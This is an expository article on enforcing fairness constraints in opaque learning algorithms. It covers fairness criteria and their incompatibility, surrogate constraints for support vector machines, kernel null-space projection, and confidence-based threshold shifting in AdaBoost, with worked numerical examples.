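# Enforcing fairness constraints on opaque learning algorithms, and what interpretability would have to provide

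## What a fairness constraint asks of a learning algorithm

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently without good reason, and what can be done when they do. Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use models fitted to past records to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. A fairness constraint is a condition that these decisions must meet while the model stays as accurate as possible. It usually requires some rate to be equal across groups.

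Many widely used learning algorithms produce opaque models, meaning that people cannot tell from a model's inner workings why it decides as it does or which part to change. Support vector machines draw a boundary between cases in a space of very many dimensions. Boosting adds up hundreds of small rules. Tensor factorization compresses large tables of interactions into a handful of hidden factors. Even if everyone agreed on what fairness meant, such algorithms could be hard to make fair for two separate reasons: an interpretive difficulty, because nobody can see what to fix, and a mathematical one, which affects transparent models too.

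### Training, scores and thresholds

Training starts from a table of past cases. For a lender, each row holds what the bank knew about one applicant (the features, such as income and existing debts) and whether the applicant repaid (the outcome). The algorithm uses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and searches for the parameter values whose predictions best fit the recorded outcomes. The best fit is the one with the smallest total loss, which is the sum of a penalty calculated for each person. If repayment is recorded as 1, the penalty under squared loss for someone who repaid is 0.04 when the prediction is 0.8 and 0.49 when it is 0.3.

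The result is a function that gives each new applicant a score, here an estimated probability of repayment, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that the best threshold depends on the losses from two kinds of mistake: approving someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would repay. If the two losses are equal, the best threshold is one half. In the book's lending example, a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns, so a lender maximizing profit would approve only applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

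### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute (sex, race, age or whichever characteristic defines the groups) before training often fails to prevent unfair decisions, because the remaining columns contain proxies, which are features or combinations of features from which a model can infer group membership. A proxy can be very weak on its own. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which, when they wrote, were correlated with being female in the United States, but far too weakly to classify anyone by.

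However, many weak proxies can together identify a person's group. Suppose two groups of equal size differ in their averages by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of a set of independent, normally distributed features. One such feature identifies a person's group 54% of the time, a hundred together do so 84% of the time, and four hundred about 98%. A model with that many features can in effect rebuild the deleted column whenever doing so lowers its loss, and Barocas and colleagues note that a classifier trained without the column may end up essentially equivalent to one trained with it. Sometimes a single feature is enough to reveal the group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) leaves marital status out of a standard census dataset, where its values trivially predict the protected attribute, but keeps it in a credit-card dataset, where they do not.

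### Three criteria

If deleting a column does not make a model fair, the alternative is to examine the model's decisions. Here G is a person's group, Y = 1 means the person merits the favourable decision, and Ŷ = 1 means the model grants it.

- **Demographic parity:** each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- **Equal opportunity:** among people who merit the favourable decision, each group receives it at the same rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
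- **Equalized odds:** equal opportunity holds, and so does the matching condition for people who do not merit the decision, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

The difference between the two sides of an equation is the gap. In practice a constraint usually allows some slack, for instance a gap of at most five percentage points. The names equal opportunity and equalized odds come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who proposed them because they thought demographic parity a poor definition of fairness. (Researchers in educational testing had studied close relatives of all three criteria in the 1960s and 1970s.)

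Fairness criteria can conflict even when a classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A perfect classifier accepts every qualified applicant and no unqualified ones in both groups, so it meets equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which leaves a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points.

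Closing that gap requires deliberate errors. If the classifier accepts 45 people from each group, it rejects 15 qualified applicants in A and accepts 15 unqualified ones in B, making 30 errors among 200 people. It also creates an equal opportunity gap of 25 points, because only 75% of the qualified applicants in A are accepted, compared with all of those in B. Any common acceptance rate between 30% and 60% produces at least 30 errors. The choice of rate only changes how they are split between wrongful rejections in A and wrongful acceptances in B.

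Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can forbid even a perfect predictor and because it doesn't constrain who is selected within each group. A firm could choose its 45 from group A carefully and its 45 from group B at random. Only 13 or 14 of those from B would then be qualified, but demographic parity would still hold. Equal opportunity avoids both problems but relies heavily on Y, the recorded outcome. If Y is a product of past discrimination, equal selection rates among people recorded as qualified may do little for fairness.

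### Criteria that cannot hold together

The best-known conflict between fairness criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated risk far more often for black defendants than for white defendants (45% against 23%) and underestimated it more often for white defendants (48% against 28%). The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) repeats ProPublica's figures.

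Both could be true, and two papers showed why. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive (here, reoffend), and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score calibrated within groups can also give the two groups equal average scores, both among people who turn out positive and among people who turn out negative, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the share of each group that turns out positive). Even meeting these conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a parallel result for yes-or-no ratings from the equation FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base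 rate, PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders wrongly rated low-risk. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the FPR for black defendants must be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants.

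*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) quantifies this conflict for a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population. It shows that miscalibration between groups and imbalance in scores, suitably weighted, always add up to the score's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. In the example above, group A has 60 of the 90 qualified applicants and 40 of the 110 unqualified ones, a difference of 0.30. A score with a mean squared error of 0.20 therefore has a total unfairness of 0.06, and halving the error halves the total. Unfairness in opposite directions cancels in this sum, so a low total does not show that a model is fair, and the sum does not include demographic parity. Still, the result suggests that making a model more accurate can ease the choice between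 criteria, whereas an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only trade one kind of unfairness for another.

### Why rates are hard to optimize

Once a fairness criterion is chosen, enforcing it is mathematically difficult because most training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Gradient descent, the most common method, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the total loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss suits this method because it is a sum of per-person penalties, each of which changes slightly when that person's score changes slightly.

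An acceptance rate changes in jumps as a model's scores change. Take 100 applicants from one group and an acceptance threshold of 0.5. An update that moves one person's score from 0.42 to 0.43 leaves the rate unchanged, while one that moves a score from 0.499 to 0.501 raises it by a percentage point. Between jumps the slope is zero, and at a jump there is no slope, so the gradient gives the algorithm no direction to move in. Whether one more acceptance in group B narrows or widens the gap between the groups' rates also depends on how many people the model accepts in group A. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) add in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that for non-linear models such as neural networks, Lagrange multipliers, the standard technique for constrained problems, may swing between different solutions without ever settling on one.

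The usual way to avoid the jumps is to use a surrogate constraint, a smoother condition that stands in for the real one. The experiments in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025), for example, replace each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so that gradient descent has a slope to follow. But a model can satisfy the surrogate and still violate the real constraint. Suppose two applicants from group A both score 0.6, and two from group B score 0.9 and 0.3. The average score is 0.6 in each group, so a surrogate that compares averages is satisfied. With the threshold at 0.5, though, the model accepts everyone in A and half of B. The opposite can also happen. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 in one group and 0.6 and 0.2 in the other give equal acceptance rates, but the averages differ, so training with the surrogate would keep changing the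 model for no benefit. Cotter and colleagues warn of both outcomes.

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, observe that in-processing, or enforcing fairness during training, still generally cannot guarantee that the constraint holds, because it relies on surrogates or on penalties that training can trade off against accuracy. They add a final layer that replaces a batch of predictions with the nearest batch satisfying the constraint. This guarantees that the constraint holds for average predictions. For classification, where the criteria compare final decisions, they offer the averages as a tractable stand-in.

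A formula with three coefficients is easy to read, yet its acceptance rates jump in the same way, so none of this has to do with opacity.

### No parameter stands for "group"

Knowing that a complex model has a 12-point gap does not show which part of it to change. In a simple additive score, with one weight each for income, debts and sex, a person can set the weight for sex to zero, although proxies for sex remain. A boosted model of several hundred trees has no single number to edit in this way, and information about group membership may be spread across splits on income, postcode and occupation. Cotter and colleagues note that a rate generally depends on every parameter in the model. They contrast this with the requirement that predictions only ever rise with some input, which in the simplest case breaks down into many small conditions on two parameters each.

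Checking a criterion does not require looking inside the model. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, group and prediction. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, an auditor can compute every gap defined above from eight proportions, all of which can be counted from records. Enforcing a criterion does not obviously require more information than this. An optimizer can adjust ten thousand parameters without anyone knowing what any of them means, and post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions without changing its parameters.

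The same property is also a weakness. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. For example, a gap in loan approvals might arise because the model penalizes membership in one group, or because the groups differ in income and the model responds only to income. If interpretability can do something that counting outcomes cannot, it is probably to trace how a disparity arises inside the model, though this would not explain why the incomes differ.

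### The datasets behind the experiments

Most evidence on these methods comes from a few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed fairness research published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found that 118 articles used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit, all three of which have known faults.

Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Only about one in nine women and one in eight Black people in the population earned more than that. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more when the threshold was lowered to around $25,000, close to the median income. A method that loses little accuracy on Adult may therefore lose more elsewhere.

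German Credit describes 1,000 loans made between 1973 and 1975, with bad loans deliberately over-represented. Many papers use sex as its protected attribute, but UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, explains that sex cannot be recovered from the data because one code covers both single men and non-single women. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) still makes the error of comparing men and women on this dataset.

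The COMPAS data, which ProPublica assembled from records in Broward County, Florida, measure new arrests, which depend on where and whom the police patrol as well as on who offends. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that a processing mistake kept 998 reoffenders who should have been dropped, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates quoted earlier are probably too high for the same reason. Barenstein found that the mistake had little effect on the rates of wrongful high-risk and low-risk ratings, so ProPublica's central comparison still holds.

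Ding and colleagues built replacement tasks from better data in the American Community Survey, a much larger and more recent census product. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs its main evaluation on 120 tasks drawn from that survey and uses Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as a supplementary check.

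## Support vector machines: constraining a decision boundary

A support vector machine (SVM) is a learning algorithm that separates two classes of cases by drawing a boundary between them. With its best-known kernel, nobody can interpret that boundary, and acceptance rates jump as the boundary moves, so an SVM poses both the interpretive and the mathematical difficulty. A fairness constraint is still easy to add, because it takes only one extra condition in the training problem. But that condition constrains the groups' average scores as a surrogate for their acceptance rates, and it tends to work worst on the most flexible models.

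### The widest margin and the kernel trick

The label y is +1 for a favourable recorded outcome and −1 for an unfavourable one. A linear SVM gives a person with features x the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight per feature and b is a constant intercept. A positive score means acceptance. Many boundaries may separate the two classes, and training an SVM finds the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the boundary and the nearest training cases on either side. If those nearest cases score +1 and −1, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so widening it means shrinking the weights.

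Real classes overlap, so the algorithm allows some people to fall inside the strip or on the wrong side, but adds a penalty for each. It minimizes ‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every person i in the training data. The penalty ξᵢ, known as the hinge loss, is zero for anyone whose score is on the correct side of the threshold and at least 1 away from it. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The number C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and it is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

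A straight boundary often fits badly. It can fit better if we compute many new features Φ(x) from the old ones, such as squares and products, and draw the straight boundary among those. The kernel trick avoids computing the new features, because training and prediction need only the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) for pairs of people, which a kernel function k(x, x′) gives directly. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for two people with identical features and falls towards 0 as their features differ more. It corresponds to a feature space with infinitely many dimensions, so the weight vector w has infinitely many entries and nobody can inspect them all.

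A kernel support vector machine stores one coefficient αᵢ for each person in the training data, rather than one weight per feature, and computes the score as f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b. A loan applicant's score is a weighted vote of past applicants, in which those who most resemble the applicant count most. The coefficients show which past applicants mattered, but none corresponds to income, postcode or sex, so we can't remove one of these features by setting its coefficient to zero.

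### One more line in the quadratic program

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted SVMs to satisfy the "80% rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports, under which one group's acceptance rate must be at least 80% of the other's. They could not impose the rule directly, because it is not convex and acceptance rates change in jumps. They constrained the covariance between group membership and score instead. With z = 1 for one group, z = 0 for the other and z̄ for the average of z, the condition is

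−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ) ≤ c.

Because f is linear in the weights, the fairness constraint adds two linear inequalities to the quadratic program, which stays convex. In the kernel version, f(xᵢ) is linear in the coefficients α, so the inequalities are too. The method uses the protected attribute only during training, which matters where the law treats its use in a decision as discrimination in itself.

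The covariance equals the difference between the two groups' average scores multiplied by N₀N₁/N², a constant that depends only on the groups' sizes (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*). Setting c to zero therefore requires equal average scores.

Zafar and colleagues trained SVMs and logistic regressions on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and on records of 41,188 bank clients, comparing those aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. As they tightened c towards zero, the ratio of acceptance rates on the training data rose towards 100%, often with a small loss in accuracy. On Adult, the models closed the gap by rejecting more men and accepting more women. In the bank data, they closed it only by withdrawing positive predictions from the young and old clients, 34% of whom had taken up a term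 deposit, against 10% of the others.

The constraint does not prevent the new model from rejecting people whom the original model accepted. A variant from the same paper reverses the problem, minimizing the covariance while capping the loss for each person, and can ensure that all of these people are still accepted. It was less accurate at the same ratio of acceptance rates. The paper describes the link between covariance and that ratio as "only empirically observed".

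### Equal opportunity as a right angle

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, applied a similar idea to equal opportunity, which concerns only people with a favourable recorded outcome (the positive examples). Leave out the intercept, so that f(x) = w·Φ(x). The average score of the positive examples in group A is the average of w·Φ(xᵢ) over those people, and because the inner product is linear, this equals w·u_A, where u_A is their average position in feature space. The same holds for group B. The difference between the two average scores is therefore w·(u_A − u_B), and the constraint is

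|w·(u_A − u_B)| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0, the weight vector w must be perpendicular to the line joining the two groups' average positive examples. We don't need to compute w or the averages explicitly, because the solution is a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ). The left-hand side of the constraint then becomes a sum over i of αᵢ times a known number, which is person i's average similarity to the positive examples in A minus their average similarity to those in B. The constraint is therefore still linear in the coefficients αᵢ, even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

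For a linear model with ε = 0, the constraint amounts to a change of features. Let u be the difference between the groups' averages, and let feature i be the one on which they differ most. Solving w·u = 0 for wᵢ and substituting the result into the score removes feature i and replaces every other feature xⱼ with xⱼ − xᵢuⱼ/uᵢ. Suppose that, in standardized units, creditworthy applicants in A average 0.5 higher than those in B on income, 0.2 higher on years in their job, and 0.1 lower on debts. The substitution removes income, replaces years in the job with years − 0.4 × income, and replaces debts with debts + 0.2 × income. Creditworthy applicants in both groups now have the same average on each remaining feature (0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, and −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0), so every linear model built on these features gives the two groups equal average scores. Income can still influence the score through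 the adjusted features.

The experiments compared ordinary and constrained SVMs on five datasets. These are the results for kernel SVMs without the protected attribute among the features, with equal opportunity gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: gap | Constrained: accuracy | Constrained: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 75% | 11 | 75% | 5 |
| COMPAS | 72% | 14 | 72% | 8 |
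| Adult | 80% | 9 | 77% | 1 |
| German Credit | 74% | 12 | 73% | 5 |
| Drug | 81% | 22 | 79% | 10 |

When the models could also use the protected attribute, the ordinary SVM's gap on Drug rose to 45 points. The constraint cut the gap to 7 points, while accuracy fell from 82% to 80%. The constrained model can use group membership to compensate for differences in the other features, the kind of use Zafar and colleagues set out to avoid.

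The table slightly overstates the constraint's benefit. Donini and colleagues tuned the constrained models for a small gap as well as for accuracy, and tuning alone reduced the ordinary SVM's gap on COMPAS from 14 points to 11. The Adult results need more caution because about 75% of the records fall in the lower income class, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 75% of the time and has no gap. The constrained linear SVM, without the protected attribute, reached 75% accuracy and a gap of 1 point, which is no improvement on that model. The kernel SVM's 77% accuracy is only slightly better.

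### Equal averages, unequal decisions

Suppose one group of four applicants scores 1, 1, 1 and −3, and another scores −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance between group and score is zero and the constraint holds exactly. Yet the model accepts 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. If all eight applicants are creditworthy, the scores also satisfy the equal-opportunity version of the constraint.

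Donini and colleagues knew that average scores might mislead and proved a bound on the error. The true gap is at most the surrogate gap plus δ̂, which measures how far each group's average score lies from its average decision, counting acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1. In the example, the average decisions are +0.5 and −0.5 while both average scores are zero. δ̂ is therefore 0.5, and the bound equals the actual gap of 50 points. On their five real datasets, δ̂ lay between 0.03 and 0.06, so they concluded that the approximation was good in practice.

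Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, thought this guarantee was of little use. Training does not keep δ̂ small, so a developer can check it only on a finished model, when it is simpler to count the true gap. They also proved that the intercept has no effect on the linear surrogate. Adding 2 to all eight scores in the example leaves the covariance at zero, but the model now accepts 75% of the first group and everyone in the second. This turns a 50-point gap favoring the first group into a 25-point gap favoring the second, which is why shifting the threshold can itself serve as a fairness method.

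Their most damaging result is that tightening the fairness constraint on a flexible model made no difference to the true gap when regularization, the penalty that keeps a model simple, was weak. They used a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 training records from Adult, and varied the strictness of the constraint and the strength of regularization. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, which shifts the average but barely affects the acceptance rate. The hinge loss probably makes this easier, because raising an already correct score from 1 to 3 doesn't change the loss, and only regularization discourages it.

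Experiments on real datasets mostly supported this. On the standard Adult and Dutch benchmarks, models with a linear kernel and a linear constraint had reasonably small gaps, while those with a Gaussian kernel did not. The exception was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the Gaussian kernel did better, though neither kernel came close to parity. This is a problem for anyone hoping to constrain opaque models, because the constraint worked best on models that people can already interpret.

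Lohaus and colleagues offered a replacement, SearchFair, which adds a convex surrogate for the signed gap to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ. The model usually favours one group at λ = 0 and the other at λ = 1. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the actual gap changes continuously with λ, so some value in between must bring it to zero. SearchFair finds that value by repeatedly halving the interval, retraining the model and measuring the actual gap each time. Ten rounds narrow λ to about a thousandth of its range.

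Across six datasets, SearchFair reliably produced the smallest gaps, matched only by a non-convex method from Cotter and others. In practice it measures the gap on a sample, so sampling error remains. The theorem also does not guarantee accuracy. On the Adult dataset, every method that achieved demographic parity predicted the same outcome for almost everyone.

### Tighter surrogates

Another response is to constrain the variances of the two groups' scores as well as their averages. Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, had already called the linear constraint a fairly weak relaxation, and they added a condition that the variances differ by at most s. If Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the features in the two groups, the condition is |wᵀ(Σ₊ − Σ₋)w| ≤ s. It is not convex, because the difference between two covariance matrices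 usually has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Their algorithm separates the positive part from the negative part, which makes the left-hand side a difference of two convex functions. It then replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation around the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. The algorithm converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

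Requiring equal variances as well would not equalize acceptance rates in the example of the eight applicants. The two groups' scores are mirror images of each other, so both already have a variance of 3. Equal means and variances guarantee equal acceptance rates only if the scores follow a distribution that those two numbers determine, such as the normal distribution. Scores that add up many features may be close to normal.

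Olfat and Aswani tested their method on wine ratings, treating white and red wines as the groups, and on German Credit, comparing renters with homeowners. They measured the largest gap between the groups at any threshold. The variance condition could reduce this gap further than the linear constraint alone with little loss of accuracy, and applying it weakly sometimes reduced the gap and improved accuracy.

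A surrogate that follows the accept-or-reject step more closely does detect the problem. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) replaced each decision with tanh(c × max(0, f(x))), a curve that is zero for negative scores and rises towards 1 for positive ones. With c = 1, the example's acceptance rates come out as 57% and 25%. With c = 3, they come out as 75% and 25%, correct to the nearest percentage point. A larger c makes the curve steeper and the approximation better, but makes the slope less useful for gradient descent.

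Khatti and colleagues combined a similar curve, running from 0 to 1, with hard constraints, which the solver must satisfy even if accuracy falls. If every person's value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, each group's average is within γ of its true acceptance rate, so the true gap can exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. (Their theorem gives γ, which is slightly too small. If everyone in one group is at 1 − γ and everyone in the other is at γ, the surrogate gap is 1 − 2γ and the true gap is 1.) This guarantee does not hold for covariance, which uses a straight line with no upper or lower limit.

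The researchers trained neural networks on the Adult dataset and on a set of law students' records, and required each group's acceptance rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. With an ordinary sigmoid, the models fell well short of the target. When the sigmoid was made 50 times steeper, the achieved ratio closely matched the target. At a target of 80%, accuracy on the training data was 81% for Adult and 90% for the law students, and results on test data were similar. Neural network training is already non-convex, but adding such a constraint to an SVM makes its training problem non-convex too, so its solver is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution.

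The linear surrogate still has a partial defence in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), which proves that the hinge loss combined with a linear fairness penalty is Fisher-consistent for a criterion based on error rates. Roughly, this means that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimizing the surrogate leads to the same decisions as minimizing the objective it replaces. The proof requires the model to ignore the protected attribute and the penalty's weight to stay below a limit. It does not remove the objection of Lohaus and colleagues, whose models learned from finite samples under a fixed constraint, and it does not show which weight will produce an acceptable gap.

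### Removing the direction that predicts the group

Null-space projection changes the data so that any model trained on it has less information about group membership, whereas the methods so far constrain the boundary. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced an iterative version for language data. The algorithm first trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, whose weight vector v points in the most predictive direction. It then subtracts from each person's features their component along v, replacing x with x − v(v·x)/(v·v), so the classifier's output is the same for everyone. A new classifier can often still predict the attribute, because several directions may each carry part of the information, so the algorithm repeats both steps until linear prediction fails.

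Removing one well-chosen direction may be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a method that removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. In experiments on word representations, this blocked linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the remaining information less.

For linear models, that single projection allows exactly the same models as Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint with c = 0, which forces w to be perpendicular to the same line. Both approaches therefore have the same flaw, as do attempts to remove group membership from the latent factors of a tensor factorization in this way. A non-linear model trained on the projected data may also recover the attribute from patterns that no linear classifier could detect.

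### Projection on a kernel matrix

Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, address that last problem by carrying out the projection in the kernel's own feature space. With a Gaussian kernel this looks impossible, since nobody can subtract a component from an infinitely long list. But n training people span at most n dimensions of the space, and the matrix K of their pairwise similarities contains all the geometry that an SVM uses. The projection can therefore work on K alone:

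1. Use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict the protected attribute p from the training people's positions in feature space. The solution depends on one coefficient per person, v = (K + aI)⁻¹p, where I is the identity matrix and a sets the size of the penalty.
2. Remove the direction that the regression found. In terms of similarities, this replaces K with K − (Kv)(Kv)ᵀ/(vᵀKv).
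3. Repeat with the new matrix for a chosen number of rounds, m.
4. Train any kernel method on the result.

The new matrix is still a valid table of inner products, so SVM training remains convex. The same transformation applies to the similarities between new applicants and the training set, and no step requires knowing what a removed direction means.

The method also handles numerical protected attributes, such as age, without dividing them into categories. Störck and colleagues tested it on regression, where the model predicts a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome. The three tasks were predicting crime rates in US communities, with the Black share of the population as the protected attribute, and predicting income and commuting time in Montana, with age as the protected attribute. They compared support vector regression and kernel ridge regression, both run on the projected matrix,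 with an earlier fair kernel method and a neural network trained with a penalty for dependence on the protected attribute.

Support vector regression with the projection generally gave the best trade-off between error and fairness on income. On commuting time, it did better than predicting the average for everyone, which most of the other methods did not. On crime, the neural network and the earlier kernel method were better when the researchers required strong fairness, at least on the measure that captures any statistical dependence, linear or not, between prediction and attribute.

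A further test on the income task compared projection in the kernel space with ordinary linear projection on the raw features. The researchers ran the linear projection for up to 200 rounds and then trained a Gaussian-kernel model on the result. After a certain point, the model's error kept growing while fairness stopped improving. Projection in the kernel space also raised the error, but fairness kept improving through 140 rounds. This suggests that part of the dependence on age was non-linear and that the linear method could not remove it.

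Neither version lets a developer set a target for the gap between groups. The number of rounds controls how much information is removed, and the developer must measure the effect on predictions afterward. None of the experiments involved accept-or-reject decisions, so they don't show how well kernel projection would equalize acceptance rates between groups.

Computation is the main practical limit. Each round inverts an n × n matrix, where n is the number of people, so m rounds take on the order of m × n³ operations, and doubling n multiplies the time by eight. For the 45,222 Adult records that Zafar and colleagues used, one round would need roughly 90 trillion operations, and the matrix alone would occupy about 16 gigabytes at standard precision. Störck and colleagues chose Montana because its dataset is small. They also tried the Nyström approximation, which estimates the inverse from a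 sample of the matrix's columns, and obtained similar results on the crime data with much less computation, although the full matrix must still fit in memory.

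## AdaBoost: shifting the threshold or changing the training weights

AdaBoost combines many crude rules, which people can usually read, into one weighted vote. Researchers improved the vote more by leaving the rules alone and moving the acceptance threshold for one group than by making the individual rules fairer, even though readable rules make AdaBoost seem easier to make fair than a Gaussian-kernel SVM. Other researchers have changed the weights that AdaBoost gives to training examples. This can considerably narrow the gap between groups, but it guarantees nothing about the finished model's decisions.

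### How AdaBoost builds a vote

AdaBoost grew out of a theoretical question that Michael Kearns posed in 1988: can a method that does only slightly better than guessing be turned into an accurate one? Robert Schapire showed two years later that it can, and then developed AdaBoost with Yoav Freund, as Kun (2015) recounts in a tutorial on the algorithm. The slightly-better-than-guessing method is called a weak learner. The usual choice is a decision stump, which tests a single feature against a cutoff, such as "accept anyone with at least 13 years of education". Training goes as follows:

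1. Give each of the n people in the training data a weight of 1/n.
2. Find the stump h with the smallest weighted error ε, which is the total weight of the people it misclassifies.
3. Give the stump a voting strength of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate stumps count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of everyone the stump misclassified by e^α and everyone else's by e^−α, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 2.

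Suppose the first stump misclassifies two of ten people. Then ε = 0.2 and α = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. The weights of the two misclassified people double and the other eight weights halve. After rescaling, each of the two has a weight of 0.25 and each of the others 0.0625. The two now hold half the total weight, so the first stump would do no better than guessing on the new weights, and the next stump has to differ from it.

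The final score is f(x) = Σ αₜhₜ(x), where hₜ(x) is +1 if stump t accepts the person and −1 if it rejects them. The model accepts anyone with a positive score. At every stage, a person's weight is proportional to exp(−y f(x)), where y is the recorded outcome (+1 or −1) and f is the score so far, so the people whose scores are most wrong get the most weight.

A stump's edge, γ = ½ − ε, is how far its weighted error ε falls below that of random guessing. AdaBoost's main guarantee is that it misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−2 Σ γₜ²) of the training examples, so the error falls exponentially if every stump keeps a fixed edge. In practice edges shrink. When Kun ran 20 rounds on Adult, the first three stumps had weighted errors of 0.199, 0.231 and 0.308, but from the sixth round on the errors stayed between 0.43 and 0.51. With these edges, the bound on training error is only about 60%. The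 actual training error was 15.3%, and the error on new data was 15.2%.

A vote of stumps is fairly transparent. Each stump uses one feature, so adding up the stumps that use a given feature produces a step-shaped curve showing how that feature affects the score. A developer could find the curve for sex and delete it, although proxies such as marital status would remain.

### Confidence and the shifted boundary

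In *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016) left the stumps unchanged and used the strength of the vote. Their 2015 case study, *Fair boosting*, had compared four variants of AdaBoost on census data, and the 2016 paper extended the work to SVMs, logistic regression and two more datasets.

Dividing a person's score by the total voting strength gives a signed confidence between −1 and +1:

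conf(x) = Σ αₜhₜ(x) / Σ αₜ.

The first three stumps in Kun's run have voting strengths of about 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. If the first rejects someone and the other two accept them, the confidence is (−0.70 + 0.60 + 0.40)/1.70 ≈ 0.18, a narrow acceptance. On the census data, Fish and colleagues found that the mistakes clustered around a confidence of zero. If the model has to accept more members of a disadvantaged group, accepting the people it only narrowly rejected therefore reduces accuracy the least.

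The shifted decision boundary accepts every member of the protected group whose confidence is at least −λ and leaves the threshold at zero for everyone else. For example, if five members of the protected group have confidences of −0.05, −0.1, −0.3, −0.6 and 0.2, plain AdaBoost accepts only the last of them, or 20%. A shift of λ = 0.1 also admits the people at −0.05 and −0.1, which raises the rate to 60%. If the model accepts 60% of the other group, the two groups now have equal acceptance rates. Each of the two people admitted adds an error if their recorded outcome is unfavourable and removes one if it is favourable.

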